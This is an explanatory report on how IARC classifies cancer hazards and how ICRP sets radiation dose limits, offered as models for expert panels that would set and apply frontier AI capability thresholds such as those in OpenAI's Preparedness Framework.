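# IARC and ICRP Expert Panels as Models for Setting AI Capability Thresholds

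## What IARC and ICRP decide, and what an AI capability threshold is

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) are expert bodies that cannot compel anyone to act, but their published judgments shape health and safety law in many countries. IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), convenes scientists who decide how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer. ICRP is an independent charity whose volunteer experts recommend how much ionising radiation a person may receive in a year.

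Companies that build the most capable AI models now face similar questions. Several have published levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and somebody has to decide where to set those levels and whether a given model has reached them. A panel of outside experts could do either, and IARC and ICRP have decades of experience with expert panels.

### IARC and the question of hazard

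The World Health Assembly, which governs WHO, created IARC in May 1965, according to a summary by Pharos, a database of chemical hazards. IARC soon began to receive requests for lists of known and suspected carcinogens. In 1970 an advisory committee recommended that experts compile a compendium, and in 1971 IARC's Governing Council resolved to publish one. IARC (2019) gives this history in the Preamble, its standing document of principles, roles and criteria. The resulting series, the IARC Monographs, started with chemicals and later added mixtures, workplace exposures, physical agents such as radiation, viruses and medicines. By the end of 2019 the programme had evaluated more than 1,000 agents, according to a question-and-answer document from IARC (2019). The term "agent" covers formaldehyde, air pollution, sunlight, the hepatitis B virus and the occupation of painter.

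A separate group of experts, the Working Group, writes each volume, and only that group adopts its verdicts. In June 2024, for example, 29 experts from 13 countries met in Lyon for eight days to evaluate talc and acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical (IARC, 2024). About every five years, an Advisory Group recommends agents to evaluate. IARC chooses from these, though it can add another when a new danger looks urgent.

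An IARC Working Group classifies cancer hazards. The Preamble defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability of cancer at some level of exposure. Similarly, a concert loudspeaker is a hazard because it can damage hearing, even while it is unplugged in a warehouse. The risk is the probability that a particular listener loses some hearing, which depends on how loud the music is, how near the listener stands and for how long. IARC (2015) explained that its classes show the weight of the evidence and do not measure how likely cancer is. Two agents can therefore share a class although one causes far more cancer than the other.

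IARC's own wording has sometimes blurred the distinction between hazard and risk. The title of the series referred to "carcinogenic risk" from the start until 2019, when IARC changed it to "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

IARC names a hazard even where the risk looks small, because a low exposure may reach many people and because the level of exposure is unknown in many populations. A Working Group may use epidemiological studies to estimate how cancer rises with exposure, but only within the range that the data cover. Extrapolating to lower exposures or from animals to people is outside its remit, as is policy. IARC holds that finding a hazard should trigger some action to protect public health, but the right action varies with local circumstances and national priorities, and the Monographs do not recommend regulation or legislation.

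### ICRP and the question of how much

ICRP addresses the question that IARC does not. The second International Congress of Radiology established it in 1928 in response to growing concern about the effects of radiation that the medical community was observing. According to ICRP's *History*, it was first called the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee. It took its present name in 1950, when it restructured to take better account of uses of radiation outside medicine.

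Unlike IARC, ICRP is not part of the United Nations system. ICRP's *Governance* describes it as a charity registered in England and Wales, with a secretariat in Ottawa and a community of about 350 experts from some 40 countries. The members of its Main Commission and four standing committees are volunteers who serve four-year terms. Task Groups draft the reports, and the Main Commission approves each one before publication.

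ICRP's best-known product is the dose limit. The glossary of *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) defines this as the dose to individuals from planned exposure situations "that shall not be exceeded". The limits are given in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert (Sv), the unit for radiation dose weighted by biological effect. For workers, the limit is 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv. For members of the public, it is 1 mSv a year. These limits appear in the *Dose limits* entry of ICRPaedia, ICRP's plain-language encyclopedia.

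ICRP's dose limits are like a cap on the total noise that a concert hall stagehand may take in over a year, from every loudspeaker at every venue. They apply to the sum of a person's doses from regulated sources, and exclude natural background radiation and the doses that patients receive in medical care. Even below the limits, ICRP asks that any use of radiation do more good than harm, and that doses be kept as low as reasonably achievable.

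ICRP's 20 mSv limit is meant to keep people clear of a risk that ICRP would consider intolerable. It does not mark the point at which radiation starts to cause harm, because ICRP assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose even at low doses, so that no dose is wholly free of risk. Setting such a limit means reasoning about doses lower than those at which studies have clearly shown harm, which an IARC Working Group is not allowed to do. ICRP also says openly that its system combines the current understanding of radiation with value judgements, which reflect societal expectations, ethics and experience. It leaves national bodies to write the actual regulations.

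IARC can say that an agent causes cancer without saying how much exposure people should tolerate, but ICRP has to say how much radiation exposure they should tolerate, which it cannot do on evidence alone.

### What an AI capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For the loudspeaker, the equivalent would be a rule that any loudspeaker able to exceed, say, 110 decibels must have a locked volume limiter before anyone switches it on. The rule depends on how loud the equipment can get, whatever volume the sound engineer chooses. A capability threshold is closer to hazard than to risk because nobody needs to count listeners or hours to apply it. Like a dose limit, though, it requires someone to choose a particular level.

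Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, discusses three other kinds of threshold that developers could use. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model. It is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger, because some small models may have harmful capabilities and some large ones may have only benign capabilities. An outcome-based threshold starts from outcomes that society could not tolerate, and testers assess whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one of them. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm itself. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

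That aviation figure comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website about a discussion that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute convened at the AI Action Summit. Some participants thought a comparable figure for AI would be hard to set because the systems keep changing, serve many purposes and have little history of incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum considers capability thresholds an effective compromise, easier to measure than risk and closer to the danger than compute, and reports that they are the most common type in developers' frameworks. The term has no agreed definition. In the OECD post, the threshold includes the required safeguard, while others use the word for the capability alone.

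OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a current example, has two capability levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as a capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels, in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

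OpenAI restated and applied this wording in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so its text may change. OpenAI was still using the Critical level on 5 November, when it gave that rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

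### Setting a threshold and judging a model against it

Setting a capability threshold and judging whether a model has reached it are separate jobs. Somebody at OpenAI had to write the sentence about zero-day exploits, and somebody had to decide that Astra fitted it. In the concert hall, one person chooses 110 decibels as the level that calls for a limiter, and another measures the sound. A capability panel (a body of experts with authority over such questions) could do either job or both, but they require different skills. Whoever sets a threshold has to answer the OECD post's question, "how safe is safe enough?", which no experiment can settle. Whoever judges a model needs to know what the tests show and how far to trust them.

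ICRP resembles the panel that sets the threshold. It recommends dose limits for workers and the public but does not rule on whether a particular hospital or worker has broken them. Employers and regulators check that, largely by adding up readings from workers' dosimeters.

IARC resembles the panel that judges. A Working Group judges a particular agent by applying criteria that IARC set in advance to a body of evidence. It asks whether the agent can cause cancer at all, whereas a panel on Astra would ask whether the model's ability reaches a certain level. Still, both verdicts depend on the strength of the evidence. OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" in August to "meets" in September, and it attributed the change to more evidence and further evaluations. A scale that ranks strength of evidence could include both statements.

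Determining whether a threshold has been crossed is likely to be harder for AI than for radiation. Radiation limits are expressed in millisieverts, and there are established methods for measuring them, so most of the difficulty is in setting the limit. OpenAI's threshold has no unit, so each person who applies it must judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a target must be. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

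### How advice turns into law

An IARC classification or an ICRP limit is not legally binding until a government writes it into its own rules. Legislatures have done this in different ways.

California's Proposition 65, formally the Safe Drinking Water and Toxic Enforcement Act of 1986, requires the state to list substances that IARC identifies as human or animal carcinogens. Businesses may then have to warn people about exposure to them. In March 2015 IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, and California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) listed it on 7 July 2017. OEHHA's *Glyphosate and Proposition 65* gives IARC's finding as the reason. Other agencies had reached different conclusions, but OEHHA pointed out that such scientific disagreement does not affect a listing.

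According to a summary by the law firm Nelson Hardiman, Monsanto challenged the decision in court, arguing that the state acted unconstitutionally in relying on IARC's conclusion, but the trial court disagreed. Monsanto appealed, but OEHHA's *Glyphosate Listed Effective July 7, 2017* (2017) notes that no court had stayed the listing, so it went ahead.

The practical effect was smaller than the legal one, because Proposition 65 does not ban or restrict glyphosate, and by March 2018 a federal court had barred the state from enforcing the warning while a constitutional challenge to it was pending. California took the hazard verdict from IARC but had to set an exposure level itself, since IARC does not supply one. OEHHA's *Glyphosate* puts the "no significant risk level" at 1,100 micrograms a day.

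ICRP's limits reach European law by a more deliberate route. In a proposal for new radiation rules, the European Commission (2012) wrote that legislation under the Euratom treaty "has always followed" ICRP's recommendations. The proposal became the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013), whose opening paragraphs cite advice from a group of experts that the new standards should take ICRP's 2007 recommendations into account. The directive limits workers' exposure to 20 mSv in any single year and requires member states to set the limit for the public at 1 mSv a year.

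Those are ICRP's numbers, but the Council tightened the rule on averaging. ICRP lets a worker's dose be averaged over five years, whereas the Directive allows this only in special circumstances. A worker who receives 30 mSv in one year and very little in the next four would satisfy ICRP's limit but ordinarily exceed the European one. Member states may be stricter still. ICRP says legislation in most countries closely follows its recommendations, which leaves room for such adjustments.

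The deliberate route is also slow. ICRP approved its recommendations in March 2007, and the Directive followed more than six years later, in December 2013. California listed glyphosate a little over two years after IARC classified it, a period that included a lawsuit.

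## How an IARC working group grades the evidence

IARC takes nearly two years to evaluate an agent, from announcing it to publishing the volume. The experts spend only about eight days of that time together. IARC's *Preamble* (2019) sets out the schedule, which studies count, the grades they can receive and how those grades determine the agent's class.

As of July 2026, IARC had not amended the Preamble since January 2019. The previous version dated from 2006, and IARC (2018) explained before the last revision that it updates the Preamble about every ten years. IARC's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026), an April document on coordination with WHO headquarters, lists the January 2019 version as current. IARC's online database of classifications, updated in July, does too, and notes that the 2019 rules apply from Volume 124 onwards. Agents in earlier volumes keep the class they received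 under older rules until a new Working Group re-evaluates them.

### From nomination to published volume

Scientists, government agencies and, since 2003, members of the public can nominate agents for review. An Advisory Group meets about every five years and looks for evidence that people are exposed to each agent and for some evidence or suspicion that it causes cancer. IARC therefore reviews mostly agents already suspected of causing cancer, so its totals don't represent agents in general. Before announcing a choice, IARC gives WHO headquarters three weeks to comment. WHO can ask IARC to withdraw an agent if WHO has just assessed the risk, or is about to, and thinks a hazard review would add nothing. IARC's director makes the final decision.

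IARC posts its preliminary list of agents about a year before a meeting, along with a call for data and a call for experts. For the June 2024 meeting on talc and acrylonitrile, that would have been mid-2023. The call for experts closes about eight months before the meeting. Two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the names of everyone who will attend, and a month later it stops accepting data.

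IARC's staff and the Working Group spend these months finding and reading studies. The staff design searches with a librarian and run them in biomedical databases such as PubMed. They look for studies on whether the agent causes cancer in people or laboratory animals and whether it acts in the body as known carcinogens do. They then screen titles and abstracts against criteria they set in advance, which would exclude, for example, a review article with no original data. Working Group members check that screening, read the remaining papers in full and record why they exclude any. Their working drafts summarise each study's design, results, strengths and weaknesses. Before the meeting, at least two members of the same subgroup who did not help prepare a draft generally review it.

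In Lyon, the members first work in four subgroups, on exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in experimental animals, and mechanisms. Each subgroup except the one on exposure proposes a grade for the evidence it has read. The exposure subgroup's work still affects the grades, because the reliability of a study of factory workers depends on how well it estimates what they breathed in. In the last part of the meeting, the whole group reviews each subgroup's text and adopts or changes the proposed grades. The chair then proposes an overall class, and the group tries to reach consensus on it.

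A summary appears about two and a half weeks after the meeting, currently in *The Lancet Oncology*. IARC aims to publish the full volume about nine months after the meeting. For talc and acrylonitrile, the summary came out in early July 2024 and the volume is dated 2025. IARC may be struggling to meet the nine-month target. The newest volume on its publications page is number 137, from 2026, although the meeting for number 140 took place in November 2025.

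### Why unpublished studies usually do not count

For all three graded streams of evidence, a Working Group generally considers only studies that journals have published or accepted. It may also use final, publicly available documents, such as government reports or doctoral theses, if they describe their methods and results in enough detail for members to judge them. IARC says this rule makes the process transparent, since outsiders can read what the experts read, and stops members from citing results prematurely.

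The rule causes the most difficulty for pesticides and medicines, because regulators may hold relevant studies that no journal has published. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) acknowledged this problem and recommended clearer terms for using such studies. Regulators, and companies acting through regulators, can now make them public before the call for data closes. They have to release enough detail for working group members to assess a study's quality and findings and check for selective reporting.

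The Working Group therefore cannot count data that a company keeps confidential, even if the data are sound and reassuring. IARC accepts that loss so that outsiders can check its verdicts. The loss could be considerable for an agent whose best animal studies are in a regulator's files. It also means that two competent bodies can reach different verdicts just because they read different studies.

### How each stream gets its grade

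The studies of cancer in humans matter most, because they can settle the class by themselves. The Working Group gives them one of four grades:

- **Sufficient evidence:** The studies show a positive association between the agent and cancer, and the group has ruled out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding means that some other factor explains the association. If workers who handle a chemical also smoke more than other people, for example, smoking may account for their lung cancers.
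- **Limited evidence:** A causal explanation is credible, but the group cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding with reasonable confidence.
- **Inadequate evidence:** The studies are too poor, too inconsistent or too imprecise to support a conclusion either way, or there are none.
- **Evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity:** Several high-quality studies, covering the full range of exposures that people are known to encounter, agree in finding no positive association. Their margins of error must also be narrow enough to leave room for little or no increase in risk.

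Even the last of these grades covers only the cancers, populations and exposure levels in the studies. IARC notes that a very small risk always remains possible.

The line between sufficient and limited evidence depends on the phrase "reasonable confidence", which IARC does not quantify. The Advisory Group defended this on the grounds that studies of people are rarely randomised trials and each has its own peculiarities. It thought standard checklists and formulas would get in the way of careful evaluation, and it wanted Working Groups to write out their reasoning and say where they had relied on judgement.

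The Advisory Group also wanted members to consider how informative each study is. A study can find no association because none exists, or because it had too few participants, ended before cancers had time to develop, or compared people whose exposures barely differed. An informative study would probably have found an association if there were one. Members who ignored this could mistake many uninformative studies for evidence of safety.

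The grades for animal studies have the same four names. Evidence is sufficient if an agent causes an increase in malignant tumours, or in a suitable mix of malignant and benign ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-conducted study can be enough if it shows the increase in both sexes. In exceptional cases, a study in one sex of one species can be enough if the tumours are unusual in number, type, site or age at onset. Evidence is limited if, for example, it comes from one experiment that falls short of these criteria, or if the agent increases only benign tumours. Evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity requires well-conducted studies in both sexes of at least two species.

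Animal evidence affects the overall class only if it is sufficient. Someone suggested that the Advisory Group reduce the four grades to two for that reason, but the group kept all four because they give readers more information about the evidence.

The third stream, mechanisms, concerns how an agent might cause cancer. Members organise much of this evidence around ten "key characteristics" that known human carcinogens often share. These include damaging DNA, suppressing the immune system and causing chronic inflammation. A carcinogen may have only one prominent characteristic. IARC is wary of one of the ten, oxidative stress, because agents that do not cause cancer can also produce it.

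Mechanistic evidence is strong if results from several different experimental systems are consistent and the data as a whole are coherent. It is limited if the studies are suggestive but narrow, or contain unexplained inconsistencies. It is inadequate if there are few data, if the studies' design is seriously in doubt, or if the results are negative. There is no separate grade for mechanisms that suggest an agent is harmless. "Strong" describes the evidence, not how potent a carcinogen the agent is.

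The Working Group must also say whether strong evidence comes from people exposed to the agent, from human cells or tissues, or from other experimental systems such as rodents, because the overall classification can depend on the source. Strong evidence can also show that an agent belongs to the same mechanistic class as a known or probable carcinogen. It can also count against a hazard by showing that the mechanism behind the tumours seen in animals does not operate in humans.

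### Turning three grades into one class

Once the group has decided the grades, most of the remaining work is looking up their combination in IARC's decision table, which is condensed below.

| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanisms | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed humans | Group 1, carcinogenic |
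| Limited | Sufficient | Strong only outside exposed humans, limited or inadequate | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong, in any system | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Any grade | Strong, same mechanistic class as a Group 1 or 2A agent | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
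| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in experimental systems, limited or inadequate | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, in any system | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong, but animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
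| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, but animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Group 3, not classifiable |
| All other combinations | | | Group 3, not classifiable |

A Working Group can place an agent in Group 1 if studies of people show that it causes cancer. When those studies fall short, the group may still call the agent carcinogenic, without having established that it has caused cancer in anyone, if it causes cancer in animals and studies of exposed people show strong evidence that it has key characteristics of carcinogens.

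Groups 2A and 2B differ mainly in how many streams of evidence support the hazard. Group 2B needs one, while Group 2A generally needs two, at least one of which must involve people or human cells or tissues. Some critics found the boundary unclear, and the Advisory Group considered merging the two groups. It decided against this because the evidence in each had been distinctly different, and because a merger would have confused readers of past volumes and required national authorities to revisit their procedures.

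Before 2019, Working Groups usually reached a preliminary class from the human and animal evidence, and then used mechanistic evidence to raise or lower it. A list of classifications from IARC (2019) records that "other relevant data" helped to raise the painkiller phenacetin to Group 1 and to lower the weedkiller amitrole to Group 3. IARC also raised aristolochic acid, a plant toxin, to Group 1 partly on mechanistic data. Under the current rules, the group considers the human, animal and mechanistic evidence together.

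After considering all the relevant findings, a Working Group may "exceptionally" choose a different class from the one the table gives, if it explains why. IARC does not limit how far the group may move or in which direction. It says that the framework may not cover every factor relevant to a particular agent. This is reasonable, since nobody can foresee every kind of evidence, but it means that nobody can be certain of the class from the grades alone.

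A Group 3 label, "not classifiable", does not mean that an agent is safe. IARC says it often means that the agent's potential to cause cancer is unknown and that research has significant gaps. But the group also includes agents that cause tumours in animals by a process that does not operate in humans, so the label can reflect either a lack of knowledge or quite detailed knowledge.

IARC used to have a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans". After 117 volumes, it contained one agent, caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. The Advisory Group recommended merging Group 4 into Group 3 because the public misunderstood it and Working Groups could hardly ever use it. IARC only reviews agents that somebody already suspects, so some data almost always point to a hazard. To place an agent in Group 4, a Working Group would also need assurance that studies had covered every susceptible population,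 exposure and type of cancer, which the Advisory Group considered nearly impossible to obtain.

The Advisory Group encouraged future Working Groups to add a sentence saying that an agent is probably not carcinogenic, where the evidence warrants it. IARC adopted more cautious wording, under which a Working Group may describe a Group 3 agent as well studied and "without evidence of carcinogenic activity".

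In July 2026 IARC's database listed 1,060 agents: 135 in Group 1, 98 in Group 2A, 329 in Group 2B and 498, nearly half, in Group 3. These proportions are weak evidence about chemicals in general, because agents are not nominated at random.

### Acrylonitrile, talc and PFOA

The first row of the table is enough to classify acrylonitrile, which manufacturers use to make plastics and synthetic fibres. The June 2024 Working Group found sufficient evidence that it causes lung cancer, mainly from studies of workers who produced or used it. That finding put acrylonitrile in Group 1, regardless of the animal and mechanistic evidence.

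PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), an industrial chemical that persists in the environment, reached Group 1 by the other route. In November 2023, a Working Group found sufficient evidence that PFOA causes cancer in animals, but only limited evidence that it causes kidney and testicular cancer in humans. Those two grades alone would have put it in Group 2A. But the Working Group also found strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people, in whom PFOA altered the chemical marks that help control genes and suppressed the immune system. With that finding, PFOA met the conditions in the second row.

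An agent's classification can depend on where the mechanistic evidence comes from. The June 2024 group graded the evidence for talc as limited in humans, for ovarian cancer, and sufficient in animals, the same grades the earlier group had given PFOA. It also found strong mechanistic evidence, but only in human cells and experimental systems, so it placed talc in Group 2A. Talc would have been in Group 1 if the same kind of evidence had come from people exposed to it.

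That seems a sensible place to draw a line, since cells in a dish don't process a chemical in many of the ways a living body does. Still, a critic could object that PFOA has the same label as acrylonitrile although the evidence against it is less direct. Readers have to consult the summary, not just the label, to learn whether an agent is known to have caused cancer in people or whether IARC has good reason to think it can.

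### Processed meat and tobacco in the same group

In October 2015, an IARC Working Group put processed meat in Group 1, on sufficient evidence that it causes colorectal cancer. Tobacco smoking was already in Group 1. IARC's *List of classifications by cancer sites with sufficient or limited evidence* (2019) includes it among the established causes of cancer of the oral cavity, for example. Some newspapers reported that processed meat now ranked alongside cigarettes.

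Processed meat is far less dangerous than smoking. In a question-and-answer sheet published with the verdict, IARC cited estimates that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about one million from smoking. It also gave an estimate that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18 per cent.

In *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded and serve neither science nor society*, a group of toxicologists (Boobis et al., 2016) argued that this kind of result discredits the scheme. They pointed out that processed meat was in the same category as mustard gas. In their view, dividing agents into carcinogens and non-carcinogens is an idea from the 1970s that ignores potency (how much cancer a given dose causes) and the different ways agents act.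 They feared health scares, needless expense and the loss of useful products, and wanted assessments that include dose and exposure.

*The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk controversy* argues that the fewer categories a classification has, the more people will fight over which one a substance belongs in, especially when the label can trigger a ban. It says each side then collects evidence for its preferred answer, as in a lawsuit. The paper also rejects using key characteristics as evidence for or against a two-way classification, an objection that would undercut IARC's reasoning on PFOA. *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity* proposes a replacement with three bands of potential carcinogenicity, which take account of both potency and mode of action.

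Industry groups also had complaints when IARC invited comments on the Preamble in 2018. IARC's list of respondents (2018) included a representative of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, government scientists and an animal-welfare group. The American Chemistry Council (2018), which represents US chemical manufacturers, asked for formal systematic reviews and a scoring system for choosing agents. Elsewhere, it complained about how IARC communicates hazards, noting that IARC had called very hot drinks "probably carcinogenic" but coffee "not classifiable" in the same volume.

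That last example is weaker than it looks, because the two findings are consistent. The warning covers drinks above 65 °C, so the suspected agent is heat, and people can drink coffee at many temperatures. The findings are still confusing to a reader who sees only the labels, which was presumably the council's point.

IARC responds that its classes rank the strength of evidence and were never meant to rank danger. Group 1 can therefore include agents that pose very different levels of danger, and risk assessors and governments decide which of them need limits.

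The Advisory Group accepted that people misunderstood the labels, but it changed less than the critics wanted. It recommended the series' new title and suggested a summary of each volume for the general public. It also considered replacing "probably" and "possibly", which can sound like statements about probability. It kept them because other agencies attach different criteria to their own phrases, such as "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen", and new terms might be hard to translate. It also kept IARC's statement that the words have "no quantitative significance".

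IARC follows the principles of systematic review when finding, screening and evaluating studies, and it publishes its search terms. But experts still use their judgement to weigh the studies, as the Advisory Group wanted.

Both sides agree that IARC's groups do not reflect potency, but they disagree about whether a public label should. The critics are right that a label reaches more people than its explanation does. Someone who remembers only that bacon is in "Group 1" does not know how much it raises the risk of cancer. However, the critics' charge that the scheme is binary is not quite accurate, since IARC has four groups, though none is defined by potency. Adding potency bands would be difficult because the human data for many of the 1,060 agents would not support an estimate. The bands would then depend on extrapolating from animals and to low doses, which is outside a Working Group's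 remit and would give people more to dispute.

Governments can also supply the missing information about dose, as California did when it set its own daily exposure level for glyphosate. The critics' case is strongest where a law bans substances because of their hazard class, without anyone assessing the dose.

### Aspartame in 2023

Aspartame, a sweetener in many diet drinks, allows a comparison of the two approaches because two expert groups reviewed it within weeks of each other. An IARC Working Group met in June 2023 and put it in Group 2B. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which advises on safe levels in food, then met and left the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. IARC and WHO announced both results on 14 July.

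Aspartame is a simple case in the table. The Working Group found limited evidence that it causes a type of liver cancer in humans, and limited evidence from both animal and mechanistic studies. That combination puts aspartame in Group 2B. If the Working Group had graded the human evidence as inadequate, aspartame would have gone into Group 3.

The two results are compatible. IARC found limited evidence that aspartame can cause cancer, and JECFA found no good reason to change the amount that people may safely consume each day. WHO explained that a 70-kilogram adult would have to drink more than nine to fourteen cans of diet soda a day to exceed that limit, depending on the amount of aspartame in each can and assuming none from other food.

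For the public, though, the critics' worry was justified. Reuters reported the expected IARC label at the end of June, two weeks before the official announcement, so many people heard "possible carcinogen" before they heard how many cans a day they could safely drink. The joint announcement then presented the hazard alongside an assessment of the risk, as IARC says should happen. JECFA's figure was far more useful than IARC's class to anyone deciding whether to drink diet soda. The class was more useful to researchers because it showed that the studies of liver cancer in people needed following up.

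The division between hazard and risk was also less clear than IARC's reply implies. As well as assessing dose, JECFA examined studies of cancer in animals and people, and concluded that the evidence linking aspartame to cancer in humans was "not convincing". IARC had called similar evidence "limited". The two phrases are close in meaning, but IARC's led to the word "carcinogenic" in a headline and JECFA's led to reassurance. In this case, part of the apparent conflict came from how each body describes weak evidence, and adding potency to IARC's classes would not have removed that part.

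IARC and WHO had been trying to prevent such confusion since before the aspartame reviews. The World Health Assembly asked in May 2017 for better coordination between hazard and risk assessments, and IARC's Governing Council endorsed an interim procedure a year later, according to IARC's *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026). Under the version drafted in 2026, IARC has to agree the timing of any review of a food-related agent with the secretariats of JECFA and its pesticide counterpart. IARC and WHO also discuss publicity two months before each meeting, and can choose to make a joint announcement when a risk assessment is available or imminent.

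The Governing Council, made up of IARC's member states, discussed this draft in May 2026. According to IARC's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting* (2026), the United States was not prepared to adopt it. Its delegate said that duplicate reviews could confuse the public, and that JECFA and similar committees had the primary role in judging food safety, including whether something in food causes cancer. The aspartame reviews support her point about duplication, because both groups read cancer studies. But IARC considers every kind of exposure, including that of workers who make an additive, whereas JECFA considers diet. Japan's delegate, by contrast, inferred from this difference that the two bodies might legitimately reach different conclusions, and he asked IARC to clarify what it meant by "consistency" between them.

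Belgium's delegate worried that closer coordination of publicity might make IARC's evaluations look less independent. The Council reached no consensus on endorsing the procedure, so it took note of it and left it as a "living document".

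## How ICRP gets from evidence to a dose limit

ICRP has little direct evidence of harm from yearly doses at or below its recommended limits, according to its *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991). It has to estimate how much harm such doses probably do, and then decide how much of that harm people should have to tolerate.

Estimating the risk is mostly a scientific matter, while choosing the limit is mostly a value judgment. In 2007 ICRP wrote that it wants to keep the two distinct wherever possible, so that others can see how it reached its conclusions. The 1990 recommendations are the best example of this attempt, because in them ICRP cut the limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20 and gave its reasons. In 2007 it updated the risk estimates but kept the main limits.

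### From task group to Main Commission

According to ICRP's *Task Groups*, ICRP first used task groups in 1962. The first group, on environmental monitoring, produced Publication 7. ICRP normally sets up a group to write one report, and the group includes both members of ICRP's committees and other experts in the field.

Four standing committees direct these groups and check the quality of their reports. Committee 1 covers radiation effects, Committee 2 doses, Committee 3 medicine and Committee 4 the application of ICRP's advice. The Main Commission, which ICRP compares to a board of directors, sets policy and approves reports.

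The 1990 recommendations took a shorter path. The task group had nine members: ICRP's chairman and vice-chairman, the heads of the four committees (five people, since one post changed hands), an emeritus member and the scientific secretary. Seven of the nine were also on the 13-member Main Commission that adopted the text in November 1990, so most of the people who approved the draft had helped to write it. IARC's experts also adopt their own text, but IARC assembles a new group for each volume, while ICRP's drafters were its standing leadership. They knew the system thoroughly, but few of the people involved could assess the draft as outsiders.

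ICRP is also deliberately slow to change its numbers. It reviews new data every year against the much larger body of existing data, but believes frequent changes would only cause confusion. Between its general recommendations of 1977 and 1990, it published clarifications and extensions in six years.

### Two kinds of harm

High doses of radiation kill or disable so many cells that tissue stops working properly. ICRP calls these injuries deterministic effects, or tissue reactions. They appear only above a threshold dose, so a limit can prevent them by keeping people's doses below that threshold.

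A dose of radiation raises the probability of cancer and hereditary disease, and ICRP knows of no dose below which the added probability is zero. It calls these stochastic effects, meaning that they occur by chance. No limit above zero can rule them out, so ICRP must decide how much added probability is too much.

The first limits were mainly meant to prevent damage that doctors could see. Cancer and hereditary effects became a concern later. The yearly limit for workers fell by a factor of about three between 1934 and 1950, and by another factor of three by 1958, when it reached the equivalent of 50 mSv.

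### From the atomic-bomb survivors to a risk per sievert

The most important human evidence comes from survivors of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers have followed their health since 1950, estimated each person's dose from their location during the bombing, and compared cancer rates among people with different doses. The group is large and includes both sexes and all ages, which is unusual in studies of radiation.

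The atomic bomb survivors received their doses almost instantly, and the clearest increases in cancer are among those with high doses, whereas a hospital radiographer receives small doses over decades. Experiments on animals and cells suggest that radiation does less harm per unit of dose when it arrives slowly or in small amounts, partly because cells have time to repair themselves. ICRP therefore halves the risk it derives from high doses. In 1990 this lowered the estimated risk of fatal cancer from about 8 to 4 per cent per sievert for workers, and from about 10 to 5 per cent per sievert for the whole population.

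The factor of two is itself a judgment about uneven evidence. Without it, every estimate of cancer risk at low doses would double.

ICRP then assumes that, below about 100 mSv in a year, added risk is proportional to added dose, which is known as the linear no-threshold model. If 1 Sv adds 4 percentage points to a worker's chance of dying of cancer, 100 mSv adds 0.4 points and 1 mSv adds 0.004 points, or 1 in 25,000. ICRP describes the model as a prudent basis for protection and "the best practical approach to managing risk", and does not claim to have observed the effect at such doses.

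The resulting figures are "nominal", meaning that ICRP averages them over both sexes and a typical range of ages, so they don't predict what will happen to a particular person. ICRP accepts this loss of precision partly because separate limits for each sex and age could lead to unnecessary discrimination at work.

### What counts as detriment

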